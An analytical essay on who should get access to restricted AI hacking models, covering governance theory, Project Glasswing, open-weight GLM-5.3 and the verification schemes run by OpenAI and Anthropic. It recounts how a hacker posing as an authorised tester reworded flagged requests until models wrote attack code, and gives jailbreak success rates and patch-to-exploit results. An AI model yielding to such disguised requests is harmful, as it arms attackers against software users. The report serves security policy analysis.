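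Suzor read the terms of service of the 15 largest English-language social networks and found that they hardly limited the companies. Most companies reserved the right to close an account at any time, and most of those said they needed no reason. About half promised to tell users when the terms changed. None set up a formal internal procedure for disputes. If a user won a case in court, the terms typically capped the company's liability at around $100 or excluded it altogether.

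A company can argue that its customers agreed to its rules. If consent is enough, the other values hardly matter. Suzor objects that social network users mostly do not read the terms, cannot negotiate them and would lose their contacts if they left. This objection is weaker for AI developers, whose business customers have lawyers and no network of contacts to lose. For example, a bank that signs a contract for a restricted model probably consents to the audit clause.

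But the bank cannot agree on behalf of others, as Lazar pointed out, and a refused applicant never got any terms to sign. The same problem arises when a doctor and a patient agree on an expensive treatment. *Can clinical ethics committees be legitimate actors in bedside rationing?* argues that their agreement is not enough to make the decision legitimate, because other patients could have used the same resources. Similarly, a developer and its first 50 partners may be happy with an agreement that leaves the 51st applicant worse off.

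Asking everyone for consent would not solve the problem either. Nyrup notes that consent works well when one patient weighs risks and benefits by her own values, but that a single stubborn person should not be able to deprive everyone else of a large benefit. Facebook tried voting instead. In 2009 it let users vote on changes to its terms and promised to treat the result as binding if more than 30% of active users took part. Suzor reports that 668,872 people voted in a later ballot, and 88% of them opposed the changes. The voters were less than 1% of users, well below the threshold Facebook had set, so the company went ahead. It was also free to drop its commitment to binding votes, and it did.

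### Accountability needs someone who can ask questions

The Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than common usage, in which "accountability" often means any kind of openness or good behaviour.

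Each part of the definition excludes something that developers might offer instead of accountability. A company that publishes a long report on a new model is transparent, but no particular body has to read the report or can demand answers about it. A company that consults outside experts before a launch gets useful advice, but Bovens treats consultation as an input to a decision, whereas accountability comes afterwards. An explanation that the company can choose not to give does not meet the definition's requirement of an obligation.

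The consequences need not be fines. Bovens avoids the word "sanction" because some effective forums cannot punish anyone. An ombudsman, who investigates complaints against public bodies, often has no formal enforcement powers but can still get people redress. An audit office can expose waste and leave parliament to put pressure on a minister. Similarly, an outside reviewer could examine a developer's access decisions and leave a regulator to act on the findings.

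An actor can also be highly accountable to the wrong people. Buchanan and Keohane say this of the World Bank, which traditionally answered to its biggest donor countries and not to the people its rules affected. AI developers already answer to investors and large customers, who can question their decisions and take their money elsewhere. Those groups have little reason to ask about a rejected applicant, and a large customer may prefer that its competitors be denied access.

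### Seven tests for access rules

None of these authors wrote a standard for access to AI models. The following list is a synthesis of their work:

1. **Benefit.** No feasible alternative would do significantly better, counting the effects on people who are left out. This comes from Buchanan and Keohane.
2. **Mandate.** The company can point to some authority for making the decision besides owning the model, such as a law, an agreement with public bodies or the meaningful consent of those affected. Buchanan and Keohane look for this authority in democratic states and Suzor in consent.
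3. **Publicity.** People can find out the rules and the reasons for them, and an applicant can find out why the company refused.
4. **Relevant reasons.** The reasons relate to the stated purpose of the restriction, and fair-minded people would accept them as relevant, including those who lose out.
5. **Consistency.** The company treats like cases alike. The Ontario panels and the IMF show why this needs a test of its own, separate from having good reasons.
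6. **Appeal.** A refused applicant can challenge the decision and bring new evidence, and the company can revise both the decision and the rule.
7. **Outside enforcement.** Someone outside the company can check whether it meets the other tests and can bring about consequences if it doesn't.

The seventh test is stricter than the enforcement condition for insurers, which allows voluntary regulation. The Facebook vote is a reason for the stricter version, because a company that enforces its own promises can withdraw them when they become inconvenient.

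The list omits human rights, which Suzor includes, as do Buchanan and Keohane. A programme that persistently helped a government hunt down dissidents would be illegitimate however well it handled appeals. Most disputes about access involve nothing that serious, so the tests focus on less obvious cases.

A rule can fail one test and still be legitimate. For Buchanan and Keohane, an institution's claim to legitimacy gets stronger as it satisfies more of their substantive criteria and satisfies them more fully. The same approach makes sense here, though publicity deserves extra weight because outsiders need it to judge whether a rule passes the other tests.

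### A water utility applies for Heron

A publicly owned water utility in a middle-income country supplies two million people. Software written by a small local firm runs its pumps and controls how much chlorine goes into the water. The utility applies for the restricted version of Heron, which lacks the cybersecurity safeguards, to search this software for flaws. The developer's website describes the trusted access programme as a way to protect essential services and invites their operators to apply.

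Six weeks later the developer replies that the application does not meet its requirements. The reviewer's internal note gives two reasons. The utility's network is so poorly protected that thieves could take over its Heron account, and the developer has no sales staff in the country.

The programme as a whole probably passes the benefit test, since publishing Heron's weights and keeping the model in-house both look worse. The refusal is harder to defend, because the developer, or a security firm it already trusts, could run Heron on the utility's software and send back a list of flaws without giving the utility an account that someone could steal. If this took a few days of work, an outright refusal would be significantly worse than a feasible alternative.

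The developer could object that it isn't responsible for another country's water. Buchanan and Keohane partly support this objection, since they warn against assuming that an institution has a duty merely because it can help and nobody else is helping. The utility's own government has the first responsibility. But the developer chose the protection of essential services as the programme's purpose, so it cannot ignore an essential service when it compares its options.

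The developer has a weak mandate for the programme. Its home government permits the programme, but the people who drink the water cannot vote there, and nobody has asked their own government. The developer could strengthen its mandate by letting national cybersecurity agencies help set the criteria or vouch for applicants. That would be unwise in a country whose government wanted to use Heron to spy on journalists, so a mandate from the state cannot be the only test of legitimacy.

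The developer has only partly met the requirement of publicity. It states on its website who may apply but not how secure an applicant's network has to be, and it gives no reason in its letter. Real programmes have similar gaps. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes that give academics access to advanced AI and found that nine stated who was eligible, but six did not state how long access would last. The developer of Heron has good grounds for keeping some details private, since impostors could learn what to fake from an account of exactly how it detects false identities. Those grounds do not apply to a requirement that control computers be separate from the internet, and publishing it would show honest applicants what to fix.

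The risk of theft is a relevant reason. It fits the principle in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that access should narrow as a system's capability and potential for harm increase. The lack of sales staff has nothing to do with protecting essential services. If the developer means that it has too few people to support every applicant, that is a relevant reason, but the developer should say that places are limited and explain how it ranks applicants. The refusal passes this test only if the developer would have refused on security grounds alone.

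If the developer has admitted a water company in its own country whose network was equally exposed, it has failed the consistency test, and the security reason starts to look like an excuse. If the domestic company had repaired its network before joining, the cases would differ and the developer would pass. The utility cannot find out which is true, because the developer does not publish how it applies its security standard.

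The refusal came from an email address that does not accept replies. Two months later, the utility has separated its control computers from the internet but has no way to tell the developer. A right to reapply would solve this problem. It might not help if the first reviewer confused the utility with another company of the same name, because the new application could go back to the same reviewer, so an appeal should go to someone else.

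Nobody outside the company can make the developer explain itself. The utility could take its story to a newspaper, and the bad publicity would count as a consequence in Bovens's sense, but a journalist cannot compel an explanation. The utility's own regulator has no power over the developer.

The developer has a useful programme and one good reason for its refusal, but it does badly on most of the other tests. The refusal could still be the right decision if thieves would have taken over the account within a week. A legitimate process might reach the same result, but the developer would name the problem with the network, point to the published standard, offer to have a trusted firm run the search, and tell the utility how to get an outside review. The utility's managers might be annoyed, but they would have a reason to fix their network and no reason to look for a stolen account.

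### When the results are good anyway

A developer might reply that these procedures are dispensable. If its programme gets more software repaired before attackers strike than any alternative would, it makes everyone safer, including the water utility's customers, and few of them would give up that protection for a letter and a right of appeal.

The reply is persuasive in an emergency. Buchanan and Keohane accept that an institution can be legitimate without meeting all their substantive criteria if the alternatives are grim enough and it has the means and the will to correct its faults. If a developer discovers that its model can break into a widely used operating system, it can reasonably call the system's maker immediately, without publishing criteria first. The developer no longer has this excuse once its programme has been running for a year.

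Several writers argue that, outside emergencies, good results are not enough. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) describes a system that classifies people's benefit claims correctly but leaves them no meaningful way to challenge the rule. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) describes a hiring system that recommends applicants from each group at matching rates, although applicants cannot correct mistakes and disabled people had no part in its development. These examples show that something is missing, but they don't quite show why it matters, because a defender of such systems could say that appealing a correct decision is a waste of time.

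One answer is that people outside the company can't tell whether its decisions are correct without the reasons, the records and some account of who was refused. The tests require much of this information. If a developer asks people to trust its results but withholds it, they can't check the results and have reason to doubt them.

The other answer is that people disagree about which results are good. Suppose the developer of Heron can support only 50 organisations. It could try to protect the most users by choosing the makers of popular software, most of them large companies in rich countries, or it could try to protect the places where a break-in would do the most harm, which may be hospitals and water utilities that run old or unusual software. Both aims are reasonable, and either programme would repair an impressive number of flaws. That number would not show which aim the developer should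 have chosen, so the organisations that lose out would still need a reason to accept its choice.

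## The safety case for restricting and staging access

Developers usually defend restricted access by pointing to the harm a model could do in the wrong hands. For a model that is good at breaking into software, the argument needs five premises:

1. The model gives attackers serious help.
2. Safeguards cannot yet separate attack from defence.
3. Restricting access delays misuse.
4. Defenders use the delay to repair software.
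5. The gain in safety exceeds the cost to those left out.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a good case for testing these claims, because Anthropic made most of them in public and a competitor has since released a comparable model that anyone can download.

### Project Glasswing from April to December 2026

Anthropic launched the programme on 7 April with the announcement *Project Glasswing* (2026). The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. These roughly 50 partners could use Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work, with up to $100 million of free usage between them. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread before long, perhaps to people who would not deploy them safely, and wanted to give the partners a "head start".

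Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the programme's first weeks, reports that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic said it chose them because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also forecast that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse.

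The first such model arrived sooner, in August, when the Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, published the weights of GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's analysis of 29 September, recalled the expectation that such models would spread and wrote that "those models have now arrived". The earliest date in the June forecast was December, so Anthropic had been too optimistic about the first one by at least three months. A single open-weight model is enough for attackers, though it doesn't show that "many" companies had caught up.

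As of December 2026, Fable is still the public version, and vetted security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos 5.2. In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a verification programme with three tiers for security professionals. Anyone with enough hardware can run GLM-5.3 without approval.

### How much help does an attacker get?

An attacker has to find a flaw and then build an exploit, the exact input that uses the flaw to break in. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, assessed the two skills separately in its June 2026 review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*

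Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit building, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also reports a large improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. These simulations are easier than a real attack on a well-run network because they have no defenders to notice the intruder and respond.

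It is less clear that Mythos Preview is much better at finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities from 21 notable organisations exceeded their 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May, but Anthropic had just paid for an enormous amount of searching. Older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had reportedly run several AI scanners on it before trying Mythos Preview, which turned up one low-severity flaw and four false alarms.

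This difference supports Anthropic's case. Organisations without Mythos Preview could still do much of their searching for flaws with public models, while attackers without it lacked its ability to build exploits, the skill that had improved most. But defenders also benefit from that ability, since a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. Epoch AI thought the lower rate of false alarms could save defenders a lot of time.

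Many attackers don't need a model as strong as Mythos Preview. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, two models from late 2025. He gave vague instructions, and the models researched exposed services and wrote the attack code. Restricting Mythos Preview could not have stopped him. It could only help protect targets that older models cannot break, such as an up-to-date browser or operating system.

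There is little public evidence of how much harm the stronger models have done. GPT-5.5 went on sale without a catastrophe. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who advocates open models, pointed out more than a month after the model's release that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to it. This is weak reassurance, because victims often cannot tell which model an intruder used. By 30 October Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, was reconsidering his position after a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures that people had begun to call "Black October". He took this as the moment AI's cyber risks started to materialise.

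### Safeguards cannot see what a user intends

A company that hires someone to test its security wants them to do almost exactly what an attacker would do. The Ethiopian hacker exploited this by telling the models that he was running an authorised test. Uren recounts that in more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the hacker reworded the request and got what he wanted. A filter strict enough to stop him would also have stopped genuine testers.

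On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough to release a model like Mythos Preview to everyone. A week later it was able to release a stronger model, Fable 5, to the general public by using a filter that diverts whole topics to a weaker model. The filter does not have to work out which requests come from attackers, but it also diverts legitimate requests on those topics.

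The blunt approach seems to have worked reasonably well. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques for getting around safeguards worked between 64% and 100% of the time on GLM-5.3 and never on the safeguarded Claude models. This was a company's test of its own product against a competitor's, and a determined attacker would try more than simple techniques. Still, the launch of Fable 5 narrowed what the safety argument could justify. In April, the lack of safeguards was a reason to withhold the whole model, but from June it was a reason to withhold only certain functions from people whose purpose Anthropic had not checked.

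### How long until attackers catch up

Withholding a model delays misuse only until attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls this interval "preparation time". In mid-2026 AISI found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

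*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, put the lag in hacking ability at 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, the later model. Open-weight models are closer to the best closed ones in general ability. In May, Epoch AI found that they had lagged by an average of four months since January. *How far behind is open-source AI?* put GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model, 3.4 months behind on another general measure, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. A security team planning its repairs should use the hacking figures, which give it more time than the general ones.

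An average lag can hide how quickly a particular skill spreads. GLM-5.3 appeared about four months after Glasswing's launch. On a test of building complete exploits for known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's results as reported in *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026). On a harder test of taking full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 scored 4% and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, scored zero. Epoch AI's average lag of 6 to 7 months would put GLM-5.3 level with closed models from around February, before Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 may therefore have nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits while trailing it in other parts of an attack.

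Restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders roughly four months in the skill that mattered most. Anthropic could not have extended this period by guarding its own model more closely, because the length depended on Z.ai. Uren calls trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". That is probably true of a permanent policy, but a four-month delay can still be worthwhile if defenders get enough done.

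### What is a head start worth if repairs are slow?

Large companies fixed many vulnerabilities. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times its usual number of patches.

Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, fared worse. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 were high or critical. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic probably missed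 some unannounced patches. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up.

These figures make the headline count of 10,000 less informative than it looks. Finding a flaw does not protect users until someone writes a fix and the users install it.

Suppose the head start lasts H months and each repair takes L months, from finding the flaw to installing the fix. A defender who finds a flaw t months into the head start can fix it before attackers catch up only if t + L ≤ H. If defenders find flaws at a steady rate during the head start, they fix a share (H − L) / H of them in time, or none if L is longer than H.

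| Head start | Repair takes two weeks | Repair takes three months | Repair takes six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 months | 88% | 25% | 0% |
| 6 months | 92% | 50% | 0% |
| 12 months | 96% | 75% | 50% |

Two weeks is the average time Anthropic reported for patching a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. If that average covers only flaws that have already been patched, it leaves out the slow ones, and users still have to install each patch. Three months is close to the software industry's convention of publishing a flaw 90 days after its discovery. Six months illustrates how long a hospital or water company might need if it has to test each update and schedule downtime.

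The first partners had about four months before GLM-5.3 appeared. The power, water and healthcare organisations that joined in June had two to three months, less the time they spent meeting Anthropic's security requirements. Based on the table, the organisations with the slowest repairs appear to have had the shortest head start.

A head start helps more if defenders find most of the flaws early. With a four-month head start and three-month repairs, defenders who find every flaw in the first month can fix them all in time, provided the rush of reports doesn't slow the repairs. A head start also helps when repairs finish after it ends. Suppose repairs take six months and, without a head start, defenders would find each flaw only when attackers caught up. The software would then be exposed for six months. With a four-month head start and a steady rate of discovery, the average exposure falls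 to four months, because repairs have been under way for an average of two months when attackers catch up.

Patches also create a danger, since an attacker can compare the old and new code to find the flaw that was fixed. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported that Mythos, working from published patches, produced a first demonstration attack on the core of Windows within 31 minutes. It built 8 distinct exploits from 21 patches, the slowest in about 5.7 hours.

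The same method works with GLM-5.3. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave the model Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published in its source code but not yet released to users. GLM-5.3 built web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer, and these worked against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, although the whole project cost over $100,000. Similar attacks on Chrome failed.

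Mozilla had been among the most successful users of Mythos Preview, but its browser was still vulnerable in the days between publishing a fix and delivering it. For anyone who installs updates slowly, a burst of patches can temporarily raise the risk, because attackers can learn from each patch about a flaw they might not have found for months. Anthropic has responded by shifting some of its support from finding flaws to fixing them. Delivering patches faster would help these users more than finding more flaws.

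### Learning from a limited release

Developers also argue that a limited release teaches them things they could not learn in the laboratory. This argument for staging doesn't depend on defenders fixing vulnerabilities before attackers catch up, and it applies to risks other than hacking.

Glasswing offers some support for staging access. Anthropic said at the launch that it would first test and refine new safeguards on a forthcoming Opus model, which posed less risk than Mythos Preview. It promised a public report within 90 days and published its update after 45. The programme also showed how badly repairs lagged behind discovery, which led Anthropic to change the help it gave. The figures of 530 and 75 gave outsiders a measure of this lag, which some experts might have predicted.

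What a developer can learn about a model depends on who has access to it. Fifty carefully chosen partners can show whether the model is useful for defence, but they have no reason to disguise a criminal request as an innocent one, so they reveal little about how attackers will try to get past the safeguards. They also cannot show how often a filter will block ordinary programmers. The developer needs many ordinary users to find that out, which is an argument for releasing a weaker or more heavily guarded version fairly soon.

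As with GPT-2, finding no misuse after a cautious release does not show that the caution was needed. A developer can reduce this problem by saying in advance what it wants to learn, how long that should take and which result would lead it to widen access. Without such a plan, the developer could use this argument to justify almost any delay, because there is always more to learn.

### The case for wider access

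Critics of restriction think everyone would be safer if more people had good tools. A developer could widen access by letting many more people use a model on its own servers or by publishing the weights, and these two options carry quite different risks.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues for open weights as the default even for the most capable models. Anyone can inspect such a model for hidden faults, adapt it to local needs and use it without sending confidential data to a supplier. The essay acknowledges that open models are easier to misuse and may be impossible to withdraw. It supports restricting them only when there is solid evidence that the risk is unacceptable and that no less burdensome measure would reduce it enough. According to the essay, even the best models gave bad actors only a negligible advantage as of August 2025.

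That was no longer true by the following spring. Mythos Preview's attacks on major operating systems and browsers were the kind of specific evidence the essay's standard required, so someone who accepted that standard could consistently have opposed publishing the weights in April 2026. The essay's proposed alternatives, including third-party evaluation before release, would have confirmed the danger without fixing any of the vulnerable software.

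Open weights also help defenders. A hospital can search its own code with a model that runs in its own building and that no supplier can alter or switch off. AISI lists similar advantages and found the open-weight models it tested much cheaper to run than closed models that performed similarly. A full simulated attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with roughly $85 with either of two comparable Claude models. However, attackers benefit from the same lower cost and can usually act faster than a hospital can update its machines.

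The case for wider access on the developer's own servers is harder to dismiss. In three weeks, companies using Claude Security, a product that then ran on the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic explained that these companies were fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers who receive reports from outside. The comparison with open-source fixes is rough because the 2,100 included flaws of any severity. Even so, it suggests that the organisations best able to use a strong model are often those that own the software, and there are far more than 200 of them. Anthropic itself expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools.

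Another criticism, which Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) makes, is that efforts to keep models from bad actors may divert resources from strengthening weak systems and concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies. Under Glasswing, Anthropic both restricted the model and paid for repairs. But it donated only $4 million to open-source security, compared with $100 million in usage credits, even though the shortage was of people to make the fixes.

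### Does restricting access pass the test of benefit?

The restriction on Mythos Preview between April and August 2026 probably passes, because no feasible alternative looks significantly better. Publishing the weights and keeping the model in-house were both worse. A general release with blunt safeguards came only two months later, and it's hard to know whether Anthropic could have had it ready in April.

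It is less clear that the group had the right size and membership. Exclusion left other organisations worse off, although they could do much of their searching for flaws with public models, and many of them run software that the partners were repairing. Adding more people to report flaws to overworked volunteers would have achieved little. Anthropic might have done noticeably better by including more organisations able to fix their own code and by admitting slow-moving utilities in April rather than June, though it would have had to check their security first.

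The answer also holds only for a limited time. Now that people can download GLM-5.3, refusing a hospital access to exploit building at the level of Mythos Preview protects hardly anyone. Newer models need a fresh assessment. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete simulated attacks, Mythos Preview scored 29.2% in Epoch AI's records, and Anthropic reports 76.3% for Mythos 5.2. If the two figures are comparable, a restriction can again delay the spread of a dangerous skill and give defenders a few months to prepare.

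Even if Anthropic got everything right, including the choice of partners, that would not show that Anthropic should have been the one to choose. All five premises are about the effects of a restriction, which would be the same whoever imposed it. If a public agency or a consortium of software makers had admitted the same organisations on the same day, those organisations would have repaired the same flaws.

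Anthropic could also argue that nobody else was able to decide in time. This argument was strong in April but weakens with each new version, as the need for such decisions becomes predictable. At the launch, Anthropic suggested that an independent body of private and public organisations might be ideal for this work in the medium term.

Some of the choices also require value judgments. A water company with two million customers serves far fewer than the 100 million people that Anthropic estimated for most partners, but an attack might hurt its customers much more. Tests of a model's hacking ability cannot settle whether to protect the larger group or the people who would suffer most.

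## Choosing who gets in: criteria, identity checks and appeals

Anthropic picked the first partners in Project Glasswing itself. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have both set up schemes that far more people can apply to. There are now written requirements to examine, and applicants can describe what happened when they tried to meet them.

OpenAI began its scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. In April, it promised in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) to use "clear, objective criteria" and to automate decisions over time, so that it would not choose arbitrarily between legitimate users. It also said that deciding centrally who gets to defend themselves was neither practical nor appropriate.

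### An application to Daybreak

Suppose a freelance researcher who looks for flaws in open-source software wants to join the scheme, which OpenAI now calls Daybreak. She must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan and turn on Advanced Account Security, a stricter way of signing in. She also needs a physical security key, a small device that proves she is the one logging in, because OpenAI doesn't accept a passkey saved on her phone. She must meet these requirements before she can start the identity check, in which she photographs an official document for Persona, an outside verification company. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and OpenAI cannot approve her if it is unavailable to her account.

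Companies apply separately, through an administrator. OpenAI may ask what the organisation does, what defensive work it plans and which workspace it will use. Signing a contract or buying a subscription does not guarantee access.

OpenAI says it weighs factors such as identity and trust, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, but it doesn't say how much each one counts. Identity, risk and intended use all help show whether an applicant is dangerous, while the ability to strengthen the ecosystem is about how useful she is to everyone else. A hobbyist who only wants to check her own code may be safe and have nothing to offer the ecosystem. If OpenAI turns her down for that reason, it is deciding who gets to defend themselves based on how useful they are to others.

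If OpenAI approves the freelancer, she gets the lower of two tiers:

| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models |
| Daybreak Red | Businesses and other organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest general models too, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model trained for security work |
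| Red, with a further approval | Selected Red organisations | GPT-6 Cyber |

Red allows far more advanced security work than Blue. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI reported how often its models answered requests for advanced work, such as getting round a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of them with normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6 Cyber answered 95.0%. Blue was therefore almost useless for such work in August, though it did lift blocks on more ordinary defensive tasks, which the test did not cover. The freelancer cannot apply for Red. OpenAI says some individuals may have it "as an exception" but does not explain how they got it.

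OpenAI may withdraw her access to Blue if her paid plan lapses, if she turns off the extra account security or if she no longer has a qualifying key. To regain access, she has to fix the problem and apply again. After a lapse in account security, she must also repeat the identity check.

### What happens after a refusal

One applicant who failed the check posted about it on OpenAI's community forum under the title *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*. He described himself as a security researcher at a large company, applying for his own research outside work. Anthropic had approved him at once for its equivalent programme. Persona accepted his documents, but OpenAI then told him that his identity couldn't be verified or his account was ineligible, and to contact support if he thought this was a mistake. Support replied that it could not override or explain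 the result, and that verification "does not support retries or appeals". A colleague on the same team was given access after a few tries on different devices.

The reply's ban on retries was also on OpenAI's help page in August, word for word, so it was not one agent's misunderstanding. By late November OpenAI had removed that sentence, and an applicant who fails can now try again if the site offers another attempt. Support still cannot override the decision, grant access or give details of the checks behind it, so an applicant has nobody to appeal to.

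OpenAI has also admitted mistakes. In August it found a technical fault in its verification process, withdrew Blue from the people affected, apologised and invited them to reapply under the current requirements. The forum thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) describes the case of one of them, who had used the programme for more than a month without trouble. When he reapplied, OpenAI's system found him ineligible, and support told him that it could not restore the earlier result.

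Other applicants had less dramatic problems. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification* (2026), one user lost access when his paid plan lapsed. He bought a new plan and submitted the same documents as before, but failed verification. A Russian citizen who had lived in Estonia since birth bought a €94 security key to qualify, but could not get the system to accept a photograph of his Estonian residence permit. Another participant believed that OpenAI automatically refuses new accounts. That may be only a rumour, but applicants who are not told why they were refused have little other information.

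In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, one user had recorded the messages between his browser and OpenAI's servers, which showed his account as eligible and his verification as failed. He accepted that both could be correct. He said he only wanted someone to check that OpenAI's record matched Persona's, and was not asking for an appeal, an override or an explanation of the criteria. According to him, support kept replying that appeals were unavailable.

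These reports come from people who went to a forum because something had gone wrong, so they cannot show how often verification goes wrong. Some of the writers may have failed verification for good reasons that OpenAI would rather not discuss. But OpenAI's own pages confirm the most important points, that its system has made errors and that its support staff cannot correct a verification decision.

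### Anthropic's programme and a scheme for biologists

In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a scheme with three tiers, which its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming flaws, and individuals can apply for it. Red Team Access is for organisations that test security by attacking systems with permission. Specialized Access is for the few organisations that need to run high-risk tests on systems such as power grids or the software that flies aircraft.

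Anthropic is much more exact than OpenAI about what an applicant should send. A testing firm seeking Red Team Access needs one proof in its own name, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without such proof can instead show a year of business registration, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent report or client reference. Anthropic says that meeting these requirements doesn't guarantee approval. It aims to decide on Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though heavy demand has been slowing Red Team decisions.

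OpenAI's main biology scheme covers GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for life sciences research. IT Brief UK reported that at launch OpenAI restricted access to qualified enterprise customers in the United States. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* now describes two tiers: Discovery, for everyday scientific work, and Research, for work at the frontier of biology. An organisation's representative must prove they have authority to apply and describe the research and its intended use. They can then track the application online. University labs in the United States have a separate plan, but independent biologists have no way to apply.

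| | Daybreak | Cyber Verification Program | GPT-Rosalind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can individuals apply? | Yes, for Blue | Yes, for Defense Access | No |
| Published evidence for the higher tier | General factors | Detailed lists for Red Team Access | General information about the research |
| Published target for a decision | None | Two days or two weeks for the main tiers | None |
| After a refusal | Another attempt if the site offers one | Reapply after seven days | Follow the notice, or ask support |

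Keeping individuals out of the biology schemes is defensible. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the application for using its general models in biology, asks for a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. Its terms refer to channels for reporting misconduct and to a named person who watches for insider threats. A scientist working alone has no colleagues who would notice if something were wrong. That is a relevant reason in the sense of the seven tests, even for the honest scientist who loses out. It is harder to find a safety reason for denying a university lab in Toronto the academic route open to one in Boston.

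### Publicity, consistency and appeal

Anthropic does better than OpenAI on publicity because a firm can read Anthropic's lists and see what it lacks. But Anthropic has also removed useful information from the same page, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). In October, the page listed five grounds on which an organisation might not get access, which the current version leaves out.

The two colleagues on one team may not have been like cases, although their different results look like a clear failure of consistency by OpenAI. The man who failed suspected that he had spoiled his chances by first applying through the form for organisations, but neither he nor the support staff could find out whether he was right. If he was, the inconsistency came from a software fault, and that would be easier to forgive and should be easier to fix. Outsiders also cannot tell whether OpenAI is consistent in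 granting exceptions to its rule against individuals in Red, because they cannot compare the people who got one with the people who did not.

Anthropic once did better on appeals than it does now. In the version of *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* online in July, Anthropic said it expected to decline some eligible applicants by mistake and linked to an appeal form. The page now has no section on appeals, and Anthropic tells unsuccessful applicants that they can reapply after seven days. The old form may not have helped much. A developer writing as yurukusa (2026) claimed in June that appeals by individual developers often met an automatic refusal, but gave no figures. On the OpenAI forum, by contrast, several frustrated users praised Anthropic's programme.

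Reapplying after a week works well for an applicant who forgot to attach a certificate, but for the user with the browser recording, it would only run the same software again. He needed a person with permission to compare two records, which might have taken five minutes.

### Would published criteria and reasons help attackers?

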